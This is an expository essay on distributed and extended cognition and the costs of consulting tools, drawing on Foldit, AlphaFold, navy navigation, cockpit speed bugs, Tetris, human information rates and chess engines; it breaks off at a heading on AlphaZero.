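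Later results make it harder to separate the players' skill from the quality of their software. In a contest described in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016), Foldit players built a better model than trained crystallographers and automatic programs, but the paper attributes part of the difference to the software. Coot, a standard program for building such models, mainly checks whether neighbouring atoms have sensible positions, while Foldit's energy calculation also includes electric charges and the effects of water.

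Petrides and colleagues gave Foldit players 58 published structures, chosen mostly because they were poor. The players submitted about 80,000 solutions per puzzle on average. An automatic program then refined both the winning solution and the original model. Starting from the players' version gave a better overall geometry score in 43 cases, which is expected because Foldit rewards good geometry. The fit to the X-ray data changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. Some winning solutions used only scripts and automatic tools, which suggests that software could do more of this work without a player.

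### When a network supplies the shape

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, now does much of the structure prediction that players did in Foldit's early puzzles. The user enters an amino acid sequence and gets back a file of coordinates, which opens in the same viewers as any other structure. The chemist then mostly has to judge whether the predicted structure is reliable.

AlphaFold provides two kinds of confidence score. The first, from 0 to 100, rates how reliable the structure is likely to be around each amino acid. Scores above 90 are very good, while a score below 50 often means that the real chain has no fixed shape there. The second estimates an error for each pair of amino acids, which indicates how reliably AlphaFold has placed one part of the protein relative to another.

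Suppose a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link. Both parts might score above 90 even though their positions relative to each other are little better than a guess. The viewing software still has to show them at a definite angle. A chemist who looks only at the picture coloured by that score will see two reliable parts and might mistake the gap between them for a pocket where a drug could fit. The pairwise errors would reveal the problem, but they are in a separate chart that the chemist has to know to check.

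Neither score shows why the network produced a particular shape, and the chemist can't see the geometry it used internally. A Foldit player who swaps two strands has seen which other arrangements fail and roughly how badly. Someone who opens a prediction often gets a much better shape than any player could have produced, but hasn't tried the alternatives.

Another enzyme from the Mason–Pfizer monkey virus, reverse transcriptase, copies the virus's genes into DNA. *Protease‐mediated maturation of M‐PMV reverse transcriptase into a functional heterodimer* (2026) reports experiments showing that the mature enzyme consists of two different subunits. The researchers also tried to predict its structure with AlphaFold. One model was nearly identical to the known structure of the corresponding HIV enzyme, but other runs, which differed only in their random starting numbers, gave quite different shapes.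 The researchers knew that few viral proteins had been available to train the network, and suspected that it was reproducing structures from its training data. They concluded that only an experiment such as X-ray crystallography could settle the question.

These experts found good reasons for doubt without seeing inside the network. Anyone can rerun a prediction with different random numbers, but agreement between runs would not prove it right, since the network might return the same familiar shape every time. Noticing that the model looked suspiciously like HIV's enzyme took knowledge of viruses. But the experts did not show that the model was wrong, because related enzymes often have similar shapes. They were also suspicious from the start. A chemist who trusts a wrong prediction has nothing to report until an experiment contradicts it, so published cases probably make experts look better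 at spotting errors than they are.

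## How teams and instruments think together, and whether a tool is part of the mind

Some jobs, such as bringing a large ship into harbour, take several people and instruments at once, and nobody involved follows all of the work. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studies US Navy navigation teams by treating the people and their equipment as a single computing system. This approach is called distributed cognition, the study of thinking as the joint work of people, instruments and records.

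Hutchins studies a team the way psychologists usually study a person, by asking how it represents information and what turns one representation into the next. A team's representations are easier to observe, because someone on a ship's bridge can read the log, look at the chart and listen to the reports, while a psychologist can only infer what happens inside a head.

### One position fix, step by step

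Near land, a navigation team finds the ship's position by taking bearings, which are the directions of landmarks from the ship, measured in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 090 (due east), the ship must be somewhere on the line running west from the lighthouse. If a tower also bears 000 (due north), the ship must be where that line crosses the one running south from the tower.

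Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise how the team in Hutchins's book did this on a helicopter carrier in San Diego harbour. Up to ten people took part, and they usually repeated the cycle every three minutes.

| Step | Where the information is afterwards |
|---|---|
| On a signal, an observer at the side of the ship points a telescopic sight at a landmark | In the direction of the sight |
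| The observer reads the bearing from a compass scale | In the observer's memory, as three digits |
| The observer reports the bearing over the intercom | In the spoken words, for a moment |
| A recorder writes it down and repeats it aloud | In the log |
| A plotter sets the bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line through the landmark | In a line on the chart |
| The plotter does the same with two more bearings | In the small triangle where the three lines meet |

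Someone working from coordinates would need algebra. If the ship is *x* miles east and *y* miles north of some fixed point, a landmark at (*x*₁, *y*₁) with a bearing of θ₁ gives the equation

(*x*₁ − *x*) cos θ₁ = (*y*₁ − *y*) sin θ₁

and a second landmark gives another. The plotter solves both equations by drawing two lines. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's own summary, in which every step is trivial for the person who performs it, and the steps in the right order compute the position. The mathematics went into the chart and the protractor long before the ship sailed.

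The navigator can find the ship's speed just as easily, by measuring the distance in yards between two fixes taken three minutes apart and dropping the last two zeros. If the fixes are 1,500 yards apart on the chart, the speed is 15 knots. This works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and an hour contains twenty periods of three minutes.

People can also navigate without any of this equipment. Keller and Bazerman describe the traditional navigators of Micronesia, who track their position by watching how nearby islands line up with the sun and stars, and imagine islands where none are in sight. They do in their heads much of what the Navy team does on paper. An advantage of the Navy's method is that a beginner can contribute after learning one small part of the job.

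### Speeds marked on a dial

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the same method to pilots landing an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. A jet's wings in their normal shape can't hold it up at landing speed, so the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps to get more lift. The plane may stall and lose height if they do this too late, and the fast air puts a heavy load on the panels if they do it too early. The right speeds depend on the plane's weight, so they change from flight to flight.

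About half an hour before landing, when the crew is not very busy, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a gauge. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a printed booklet. This card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial.

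As the plane slows, the needle approaches the first marker and the pilot who is flying calls for the slats. The pilot only has to see that the needle is close to the marker and remember what that marker stands for, rather than remember 227, read the speed from the scale and compare the two numbers.

A fifth marker, coloured orange, shows the target speed for the final approach. The other pilot has to call out any difference of more than five knots from that speed. The base of the marker is about ten knots wide, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of subtracting. The designers never planned this use. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar dial told Hutchins that the specifications didn't state the width of the base.

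Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because the pilots' own memory is no better with them. He argues instead that the pilots do a different and easier task, and that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. This description seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much the markers help. Hutchins drew on airline manuals and his observations of more than 100 flights, and did not compare crews with and without markers.

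### Rules that nobody has to remember

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, made that kind of comparison with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a person moves three objects of different sizes between three places to reach a given arrangement. Their version had three rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
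3. Move only the largest object in a place.

Eighteen students each solved the puzzle with three sets of objects. The rules were the same every time, but some of the objects made it impossible or messy to break a rule.

| Objects | Rules to remember | Rules built into the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Rings on poles | 1 and 2 | Rule 3, because the largest ring is always on top |
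| Full cups of coffee in stacks | 1 | Rule 2, because a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee, and rule 3, because only the top cup is free |

The students took longest and made the most errors with the oranges, and did best with the coffee. The difference between the oranges and the coffee was statistically significant for both time and errors. The rings came in between. Students made significantly fewer errors with them than with the oranges, but the difference in time was less certain, and the rings and the coffee did not differ clearly on either measure.

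The students broke only rules they had to remember, never the built-in ones. In another experiment, 24 students solved four puzzles, each with only one rule to remember, and made no errors. When Zhang and Norman asked students afterwards to state the built-in rules, few could. A built-in rule is like a built-in module in that it guides people without their having to consult it or even know what it is, though only while the cups are in front of them.

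The students may also have taken a hint from the coffee. The puzzle is nearly solved once the smallest or medium object is in its final place, and students who couldn't put a small cup on a larger one tended to deal with the smallest cup first. They did so in 16 of 18 games, compared with 11 of 18 with the oranges and 10 of 18 with the rings. So the benefit probably comes from more than having less to remember.

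Zhang and Norman also found that people could take ten times as long per necessary move on one puzzle as on another, but those puzzles had different numbers of rules. The sixteen-fold difference Cheng cites is between versions with the same underlying structure, so it is better evidence of how much the representation alone can matter. However, it is the largest difference, and the usual difference may be much smaller.

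Some external formats work better than others. In a further experiment, 36 students had to remember all three rules while Zhang and Norman varied whether size, colour or position carried the information. The students were generally fastest and made the fewest errors with position, which a pilot also uses when comparing a needle with a marker.

### How these systems fail

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report that the navigation teams they observed made mistakes at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of their own errors.

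One reason is that the plotter uses three lines when two would be enough to give a position. Suppose an observer reads a bearing of 167° as 176° for a landmark two nautical miles away. The line on the chart will miss the ship's true position by about 580 metres. If the plotter has only one other line, the two will still cross at a point, but in the wrong place. With three lines, the triangle they form will usually be much too large. The team can't tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong, but they can compare the result with radar and other readings.

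The Navy's career path also helps. Sailors start with simple jobs such as taking bearings and move up to plotting, so a plotter who notices a bad bearing has usually done the observer's job and can guess what went wrong.

Observers often pass on mistakes they could have caught. To them, a bearing may be just three digits to read out. If they thought of it as a direction, they might notice that the number puts a landmark on the wrong side of the ship. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing observers the full circle of directions instead of the small part visible on their instrument. Breaking the work into easy steps can remove the meaning that would help someone recognise an error.

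Spoken messages can also get lost. A spoken number is gone once it has been said, so a listener who is busy at that moment will miss it. Pilots guard against this by repeating numbers back. Under a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention left to notice other people's.

Checks are much weaker when everyone relies on the same source. If one pilot opens the booklet at the wrong card, both pilots may set their markers from it, and the two dials will agree even though both are wrong. The pilots could catch this mistake by comparing the weight on the card with the weight on the gauge, but nothing in the routine would reveal a faulty gauge.

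The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 because of a shared error like this. Its GPS antenna cable had come loose, and the receiver had switched to estimating the ship's position from its course and speed. The autopilot steered by this estimate for more than a day. The officers' radar map used the same estimate, so it seemed to confirm that the ship was on course. *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* uses the accident to argue that automation creates new ways for errors to arise and delays their discovery.

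Even when nothing goes wrong, coordination takes time. A ship moving at ten knots covers about 930 metres in the three minutes between fixes, so the latest position on the chart is always a little out of date. More people or more communication won't necessarily help. In Hutchins's computer simulations of groups of communicating networks, networks that exchanged interpretations too early could all settle on the same wrong one before any had properly processed the evidence.

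### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a notebook can literally hold some of a person's beliefs. They imagine a woman, Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too.

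Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her, so he also had the belief before he looked it up. They argue more generally that a process outside the head should count as thinking if it would clearly count as thinking inside the head. For example, players of the video game Tetris often press a button to turn a falling piece and see whether it fits, because this is faster than imagining the turn.

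This doesn't make everyone with a library card a believer in everything in the library. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily and directly.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

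They consider the first three crucial but are less sure of the fourth, since people might acquire some beliefs without noticing. By these standards, some files on a person's computer may qualify, but the internet as a whole probably doesn't. Another person, such as a partner or an accountant, could qualify in principle, given enough trust and easy access.

One objection is that someone could take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that she can't use her memory when she is asleep, yet we don't say her beliefs vanish. Another objection is that Inga's memory has a much faster connection to the rest of her thinking. They respond by imagining Lucy, whose memory has an unusually poor connection because of a biological quirk. Lucy retrieves her beliefs less efficiently, but she still has them.

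### Whether a connection is enough

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a thinking system (coupling) doesn't make something part of it (constitution). The kidneys couldn't filter blood if the heart didn't pump it to them, but the heart doesn't filter anything. In the same way, Otto's thinking could depend on his notebook without any of it happening in the notebook.

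Adams and Aizawa want an independent test of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that thoughts have meaning in their own right, unlike ink marks, which have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them. Blomberg reports that they accept distributed cognition as a theory of naturally occurring computation, including computation by groups and instruments, but hold that, as a matter of fact, the processes that meet their test all take place in brains.

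Supporters of the extended mind reply that a notebook can be part of a mind without thinking on its own, just as a single neuron can, because of what it does in a larger system. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, not merely that it is connected to him. A guidebook he used once would also be connected to him for a while, but they would be much less willing to count its contents among his beliefs.

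That reply depends on how closely the notebook matches memory, and the match is imperfect. If Inga hears that 53rd Street is closed today, she will probably realise at once that this affects her trip. Otto could write down the closure on one page and have the museum's address on another, and he wouldn't connect the two until he happened to read both. A supporter can say that this makes Otto's memory a poor one, and that people with poor memories still have beliefs. It's hard to see what observation would settle the matter, since both sides agree about what Otto does.

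The philosopher Robert Rupert takes a more modest view, which Blomberg also describes. He holds that understanding how people think may require studying how they use their surroundings, but that the thinking need not extend outside the person.

### Comparing performance without an answer

Researchers can compare people with machines without settling any of this. An experimenter could send Otto and Inga on the same twenty errands, time them and count their wrong turns. The results would be the same whether or not the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

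The conditions on Otto's notebook are still useful because they mark real differences between a tool and a built-in module. A tool may not be there when its user needs it, and Otto has to think of opening the notebook, whereas vision works without a decision to use it. Speed matters more here than in the argument about belief. Lucy's slow memory may not stop her from believing where the museum is, but it would put her at a disadvantage in any task that needed thousands of facts in quick succession. Blomberg notes that Hutchins and the philosopher John Haugeland look at how densely things interact when deciding where one system ends and another begins. By that measure, a pilot glancing at a marker comes much closer to forming a single system with a tool than a chemist who sends off a calculation and reads the result the next day.

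Trust is more complicated, because automatic acceptance makes a tool faster to use and more like memory but also removes a chance to catch mistakes. The navigation plotter catches bad bearings by not accepting every number automatically, while the officers of the *Royal Majesty* accepted their GPS position much as Otto accepts what is written in his notebook. Built-in modules can cause errors in the same way, as they did for the algebra students who couldn't ignore misleading spacing.

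Clark's 2025 paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* argues that people have always built thinking systems partly out of non-biological materials, and that AI tools continue this practice. Clark also thinks people will need to get better at judging when to rely on such tools. A chatbot is usually available and quick to answer, so it can come close to meeting the first two conditions on Otto's notebook. The other two are harder to meet, because Otto wrote his notebook himself and had already accepted everything in it, while a chatbot's answer to a new question may contain things its user has never seen. Accepting the answer automatically would be risky, and checking it adds a delay that Inga doesn't face when she uses her own memory.

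## What it costs to consult a tool

Looking something up takes time and effort, known as the access cost, even when the source is reliable and close at hand. Psychologists have measured how people respond to small access costs, mostly in simple tasks where all the information is on a table or screen in front of them.

### Glancing back instead of remembering

In 1995, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz published an experiment in which people copied patterns of coloured blocks. Each pattern had eight blocks, according to Luo and Franchak (2022), and people built their copies on a blank board nearby. Pelz explains in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* that the task is useful because copying breaks down into small steps, each with its own eye and hand movements, so researchers can infer a good deal about what people are thinking from where they look.

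People can easily remember two or three blocks at once, but they commonly looked at the pattern twice for each block, before picking it up and before putting it down. They seem to have checked the colour on the first look and the position on the second, instead of remembering both. At that rate, copying a full eight-block pattern takes 16 looks, while memorising two blocks at a time would take only four.

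Pelz concludes that holding information in working memory, the small store for what a person is currently thinking about, takes more effort than moving the eyes, and that people balance the two according to the effort each requires. Luo and Franchak list other factors that affect this balance, including time pressure, how serious a mistake would be, earlier training, and how predictable the information is. When a glance takes this little effort, people mostly look again instead of relying on memory.

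### When looking takes slightly longer

Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu (2004) made the outside source a little harder to reach. They had people program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. One group could see the details of each show the whole time. Another group had to move the mouse to the grey boxes covering the details and click on them. A third group memorised the details beforehand, which made them easier to recall.

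Moving the mouse and clicking to uncover the information under a box took about a second. That delay was enough to make people rely on memory instead, although their memory was less accurate and they made more mistakes as a result.

Gray, Sims and colleagues argue in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* that people choose whichever mixture of looking and remembering takes the least time. They contrast this with the minimum memory hypothesis, that people will do extra physical work to spare their memory. The block-copying results fit either hypothesis, because glancing at the pattern was quick and required little memory. The results with the grey boxes fit the soft constraints hypothesis better, because people used their memory more when looking became slower. A defender of the minimum memory hypothesis could reply that people spare their memory only up to a point.

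On either theory, people consult a source less often when doing so takes more time or effort. A programmer whose tests take 20 seconds to run will probably skip some of them, and may miss mistakes that those tests would have caught.

### Turning a Tetris piece on the screen

Using something outside the head can also be faster than thinking. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, in which players try to pack falling four-square pieces into complete rows. Players can move a piece sideways or press a key to turn it by 90 degrees. Kirsh and Maglio distinguish pragmatic actions, which bring a player closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which mainly serve to make the player's thinking easier.

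If players decided where a piece should go before touching it, they would turn it only as far as necessary, which averages 1.5 turns for a piece with four different orientations. Players turned such pieces more than that, even though turning a piece too far means pressing the key up to three more times to correct it.

One possible reason, mentioned by Clark and Chalmers, is that turning a piece on the screen is faster than imagining the turn. A player can turn a piece in as little as 100 milliseconds, or about 300 if choosing the key takes another 200. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot study in which three players judged whether two pieces in different orientations were the same shape or mirror images.

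This estimate seems too high. The players' reaction times included looking at both pieces, comparing them and pressing a button. Only the extra time they took at larger differences in angle was due to imagining the turn. For L-shaped pieces, average reaction times rose in a roughly straight line and stayed between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds for differences from 0 to 180 degrees. An extra 90 degrees therefore can't have added much more than 0.35 seconds, which is close to the 0.3 seconds for turning the piece on the screen. The pilot study doesn't show that the physical turn is several times faster, though it may still be better because the player doesn't have to keep an imagined piece in mind while comparing it with the gaps below.

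Better evidence comes from what players do when a piece first appears. At medium speed, a piece drops one square every 150 milliseconds, so a tall piece can take about half a second to come fully into view. Turning it early reveals the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to do this when the visible part could belong to several different pieces, but not when the column in which the piece appeared was enough to identify it. This pattern is hard to explain if players were only positioning the piece, since they didn't yet know which piece it was. None of the players reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns, so they used this information without being aware of it.

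Experts also turn pieces more than they need to. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland discuss one possible reason in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*: seeing a piece in a new orientation primes the player's memory and reduces the need to imagine it.

Turning a piece in Tetris takes about as little effort as consulting a tool can. The player's finger is already on the key, the answer appears where the player is looking, and the player doesn't have to translate anything. A pilot glancing at a speed marker has a similar advantage. With most software, people have to put a question into words or commands and then read the answer.

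### How fast people can ask and read

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million.

Their example of a typist shows how they count bits. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters per word is ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text.

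In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow fingers don't explain such a low figure, because people take in information at about the same rate when they don't have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in roughly 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

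The most relevant figures for someone using a tool are those for asking a question and taking in the answer. The mouse figure below comes from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, and all the others come from Zheng and Meister.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
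| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. People don't normally speak three times as fast as others can listen, so the gap between 39 and 13 must come mostly from different ways of estimating how much information speech contains. "About 10" could therefore be wrong by a factor of three or more, but it would still be tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate the eye takes in.

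Critics have objected mainly to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, but that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

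Angle makes a similar objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the website of Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question. Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 joint groups with ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second. This overestimates the information, because a knee that is bent now will almost certainly still be bent a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister avoid this mistake by counting one bit per character instead of treating every key as equally likely.

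Angle gives a better example, a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. The choice is worth one bit, but controlling an accurate throw takes far more than one bit. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the 10 bits similarly, as the rate at which people make high-level choices while the body and the lower levels of the nervous system handle the details. Jiang adds that nobody yet knows whether the brain contains a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour.

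These objections matter less for consulting a tool, because asking a question is the kind of high-level choice that Zheng and Meister measured. A 20-word request takes ten seconds to type at 120 words a minute. A 60-word answer contains about 300 bits, counted the same way, and takes roughly seven to eleven seconds to read at the rates in the table. The whole exchange takes about 20 seconds, even if the tool responds instantly.

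The limit applies to the question and the answer, but not to the work the tool does in between. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when the speaker and listener already share a language and a situation. Similarly, a programmer can start millions of calculations by typing the name of a test. A tool can also present its answer as a picture, such as a graph or a rotating molecule, so that the user's visual system does some of the selecting.

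A direct connection to the brain might make consulting a tool quicker, but it may not help much. Jiang thinks more electrodes could reduce errors and cut out slow movements, but that people would still need time to decide what they want and confirm it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought. Simple devices are currently much slower than a hand. In the experiment with the mouse, people using a brain-computer interface called Brainfingers achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second. This is a poor guide to what surgical implants can do, though, and if Jiang's faster inner stream exists, an ideal implant would not be limited by its user's decisions.

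### A model of the cost

A simple model gives some idea of when access costs matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose a task takes time *H* for thinking that the tool doesn't help with, and *N* consultations. Each consultation takes *w* to ask, *m* for the machine to run and *r* to read the result. The total time is

*H* + *N*(*w* + *m* + *r*)

If a built-in module could answer each question in time *b*, the total would be

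*H* + *Nb*

Let *H* be 60 minutes, *w* and *r* together 20 seconds, *m* one second and *b* a tenth of a second.

| Consultations | Time with the tool | Time with the module | Tool user's time as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.5 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.06 |
| 100 | 95 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 410 minutes | 62 minutes | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 3,560 minutes | 77 minutes | 46 |

With ten consultations, the tool user is 6% slower, which would rarely matter. With 10,000, the user is about 46 times slower and needs more than 59 hours without a break. A faster machine would hardly help, because the user spends nearly all the time asking and reading. Even if *m* were zero, the user would still be about 44 times slower.

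The user can save much more time by not reading every answer. Suppose the user spends 30 minutes writing a program that makes all 10,000 calls, then leaves it to run. The calls take 167 minutes at one second each, so the total falls to about 257 minutes, a little over three times as long as with the module. If the calls don't depend on each other and the computer can run 100 at once, the total falls to about 92 minutes, 20% more than with the module.

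So the result depends mainly on whether a person has to read each answer before the next question can be asked. Sometimes nobody has to, even when each question depends on the last answer. To find the square root of 2, for example, a program can start halfway between 1 and 2. The square of 1.5 is too large, so it next tries 1.25, whose square is too small, and it keeps halving the gap. A simple rule determines each step from the last result, so nobody has to read the results along the way. A chemist who decides which part of a drug to change by looking at how it fits into a protein may not be able to state such a rule.

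Many tasks fall somewhere in between. If the user has to look at the results after every hundred calls and choose what to try next, this adds 100 rounds of asking and reading at 20 seconds each and brings the total to about 290 minutes, much closer to the fully automatic case than to 59 hours. As people learn, they can also turn more of their judgement into rules, as some Foldit players did with their scripts.

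The model treats *N* as fixed, which is probably its biggest flaw. The people with the grey boxes consulted their source less when it took an extra second, and few people would consult a tool 10,000 times at 20 seconds each. Most would pick the questions that seemed most important and guess the answers to the rest. So slow access may more often make the work worse than make it take 46 times as long. Skill helps because an experienced programmer may find a bug with ten well-chosen tests, while a beginner needs a hundred.

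Practice can also reduce *w* and *r*, as it does for users of a mental abacus. The model assumes that the tool and the module give equally good answers and that no information is lost between the machine and the user.

### Whether people can understand anything, given time

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On his view, other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools. If he is right, a codic cortex could help someone understand a program much sooner, but an ordinary programmer could in principle reach the same understanding.

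According to the theory of computation, a very simple computer can run any program that a more complicated one can, given enough time and storage. A person with enough paper and patience can therefore compute anything a machine can.

Calculating by hand can take a lot of patience. Suppose someone wants to work out the next token (a word or part of a word) from a language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. They have to multiply nearly every parameter by another number and add the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or about 14 billion in all. At one operation per second, with no sleep and no mistakes, the calculation takes about 440 years.

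One operation per second is also optimistic. If each multiplication took a minute and the additions took no time, the 7 billion multiplications would take more than 13,000 years. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the parameters come to 112 billion bits. Just reading them at 50 bits a second, the top of the range in Zheng and Meister's table, would take about 71 years.

A person without a computer would need 440 years to produce one token, which is a good reason not to rely on the claim that people can compute anything "in principle" when asking what they can do in a working life. This has little bearing on what people can do with computers, though. Many laptops can run a model of this size and produce several tokens a second. A person who uses one has extended their speed and memory with a tool, as Deutsch says people can, and gets the same token in a fraction of a second.

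The hand calculation also doesn't show that understanding the model would take 440 years. Someone who finished it would know the next token but might not know why the model produced it. People often understand a process without following every step. A programmer can see that a loop adds up a list of numbers without adding them, and physicists can understand a calculation with thousands of Feynman diagrams without working through each one. Deutsch's claim is about explanations like these, so it needs more support than the fact that people can follow any program.

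The best support is probably the history of science. People with much the same brains as their ancestors have come to understand stars, atoms and genes, none of which human brains evolved to handle. They do not seem to be stuck the way Laplace's rule is with the repeating coin. But the history of science includes only what people have managed to explain, so it would not reveal any explanations that are beyond people.

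Deutsch's claim also treats outside memory as if it could replace memory inside the head. Paper can hold any number of facts, but a reader can consider only a few of them together. Some explanations might depend on seeing how thousands of facts fit together at once. People have often dealt with this by inventing a shorter description, such as a law or a diagram, that puts the important relations in one place, and Deutsch would presumably expect them to keep succeeding. But some subjects may have no description short enough to take in at once, and a person could then check every part of an explanation and still not see why the whole is true.

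Researchers could test a weaker version of the claim by giving people a correct result they don't understand, with plenty of time and any tools they want, and asking them to explain it. Success would be some evidence for Deutsch, but if they failed, he could still say that they needed more time.

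## How much of a machine's skill reaches the person using it

A person can get a problem wrong even when the machine they are using could solve it. They may phrase the question badly, misread the answer, or never realise there was anything to ask.

The losses between a machine and its user multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine answers 90% of questions correctly. Its user asks in only half the cases where an answer would help, phrases 90% of those questions properly, and understands 90% of the answers. If the failures are independent, the user benefits in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36% of cases. Making the machine perfect would raise this only to about 41%, while getting the user to ask every time would raise it to about 73%.

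### Asking, reading and failing to ask

A chess player may find it easier to describe a position to an engine than to ask the right question about it. An engine is a program that searches through possible moves and rates the positions they lead to. The player can describe a position completely by listing where the pieces stand and a few details such as whose turn it is. But someone who is losing to a tired opponent wants the move most likely to cause a mistake, while an engine normally looks for the move that does best against perfect replies, so the player gets a correct answer to a slightly different question.

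A chess engine usually gives a move, a sequence of expected replies and a rating such as +1.4, which means an advantage worth roughly a pawn and a half. It doesn't explain why the move is good. If the opponent departs from the expected sequence, the player has to consult the engine again or work out what the recommended move was for.

Suppose White's king stands on the back row behind three pawns that haven't moved, and a white rook guards that row. White sees an undefended pawn at the far end of the board and takes it with the rook. Black's rook then moves to White's back row and gives checkmate. An experienced player notices this danger as soon as they consider moving the rook, without looking for it. A beginner with a chess engine at hand could have avoided the loss by consulting it, but had no reason to, because taking a free pawn looked obviously good.

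One remedy is to leave the engine running, so that its preferred move is always on the screen. This works well in chess, where it is always useful to know the best move. In most subjects, a program that gives unrequested warnings has to select which ones to show. Suppose such a program checks 1,000 decisions, 10 of which are mistakes. If it flags 9 of the mistakes and 5% of the sound decisions, it produces about 50 false alarms. Only about 15% of its warnings are then correct, and a busy user will probably start to ignore them.

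### Chess players with engines

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which people could enter in teams and use any engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, in a field that included several grandmasters with engines.

Chess ratings show how surprising this was. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

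1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. Cramton, the stronger of the two, had a rating of about 1685. Without engines, against a grandmaster rated 2500, Cramton could expect about one point in 110 games. Kasparov later explained the result by the pair's skill at directing their computers, such as choosing which positions the engines should examine more deeply. He concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than being good at chess.

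One tournament can't establish that, since luck plays a part and the grandmasters may have overruled their engines too often. It does show that someone with little skill of their own can use much of a machine's skill. But the engines of 2005 had weaknesses that a careful person could spot and make up for, and engines have become far stronger since.

Correspondence chess is the closest thing to freestyle chess today. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and players have days to think about a move. Games between leading players now nearly always end in draws, most likely because strong engines with plenty of time rarely make a losing mistake, which leaves their users few chances to add anything. But a draw doesn't show whether the person contributed a lot or simply copied the engine's moves.

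Someone could test whether a person adds anything to a chess engine by having a person who uses the engine play against the same engine alone. The test would be slow because most games would be draws. If the person's help produced 3 wins, 1 loss and 96 draws in every 100 games, it would take about 400 games to distinguish the advantage clearly from chance, and a correspondence game can last more than a year.

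A player who copies an engine's moves has nearly all of its strength while using it. Whether the player keeps any of that strength afterwards is a separate question.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

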